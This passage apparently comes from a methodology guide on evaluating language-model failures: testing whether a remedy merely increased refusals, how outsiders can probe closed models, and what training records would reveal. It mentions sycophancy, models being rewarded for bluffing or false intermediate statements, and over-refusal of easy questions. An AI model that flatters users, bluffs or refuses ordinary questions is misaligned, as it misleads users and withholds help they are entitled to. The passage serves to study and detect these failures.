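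### Checking that a remedy did more than raise refusals

Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 40 wrong and declines 10. After a remedy, it gets 35 right and 15 wrong and declines 50. The error rate among its answers falls from 44% to 30%, but it also answers 15 fewer questions correctly.

Testers can compare the remedy with having the original model decline the 50 questions on which it is least confident. If the original model also gets 35 right and 15 wrong, the remedy has worked no better than a confidence threshold. If it makes more errors, the remedy has taught the model to choose better when to answer. Testers should also include easy questions that any good assistant would answer, since refusing those only makes the model less useful.

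### What outsiders can test

People outside the developer can test a closed model by repeating a question, rewording it, removing the user's opinion from it, and asking about each claim separately. These tests can reveal sycophancy or poor retrieval, and suggest whether an answer is a guess. Testers should record the model's version and the date, because the developer may change the model between tests. They can also search public web collections as a rough substitute for the developer's training text.

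Some developers let customers fine-tune their models, and Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o this way. Outsiders can use this access to test whether adding certain training examples causes a failure. They can't remove examples the developer has already used, so they can show that such examples can cause the failure but not that they caused it in the released model.

Outsiders need the developer's checkpoints to find out which stage introduced the failure. To test a suspected document or set of examples, they need the training data and enough computing power to retrain the model, or a developer willing to run the test for them. Even an openly published training recipe may use data from closed models. Yang and colleagues point out that companies' finished assistants wrote much of the SFT data for the open models they tested, so preference training at those companies may have influenced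 that data.

For reinforcement learning, the most useful records are the model's attempts during training and the reward each one received. They would show whether training rewarded the model for bluffing, or for making false statements on the way to a right answer. The open releases that Yang and colleagues studied don't include these attempts, so outsiders have to rerun the training to see them.
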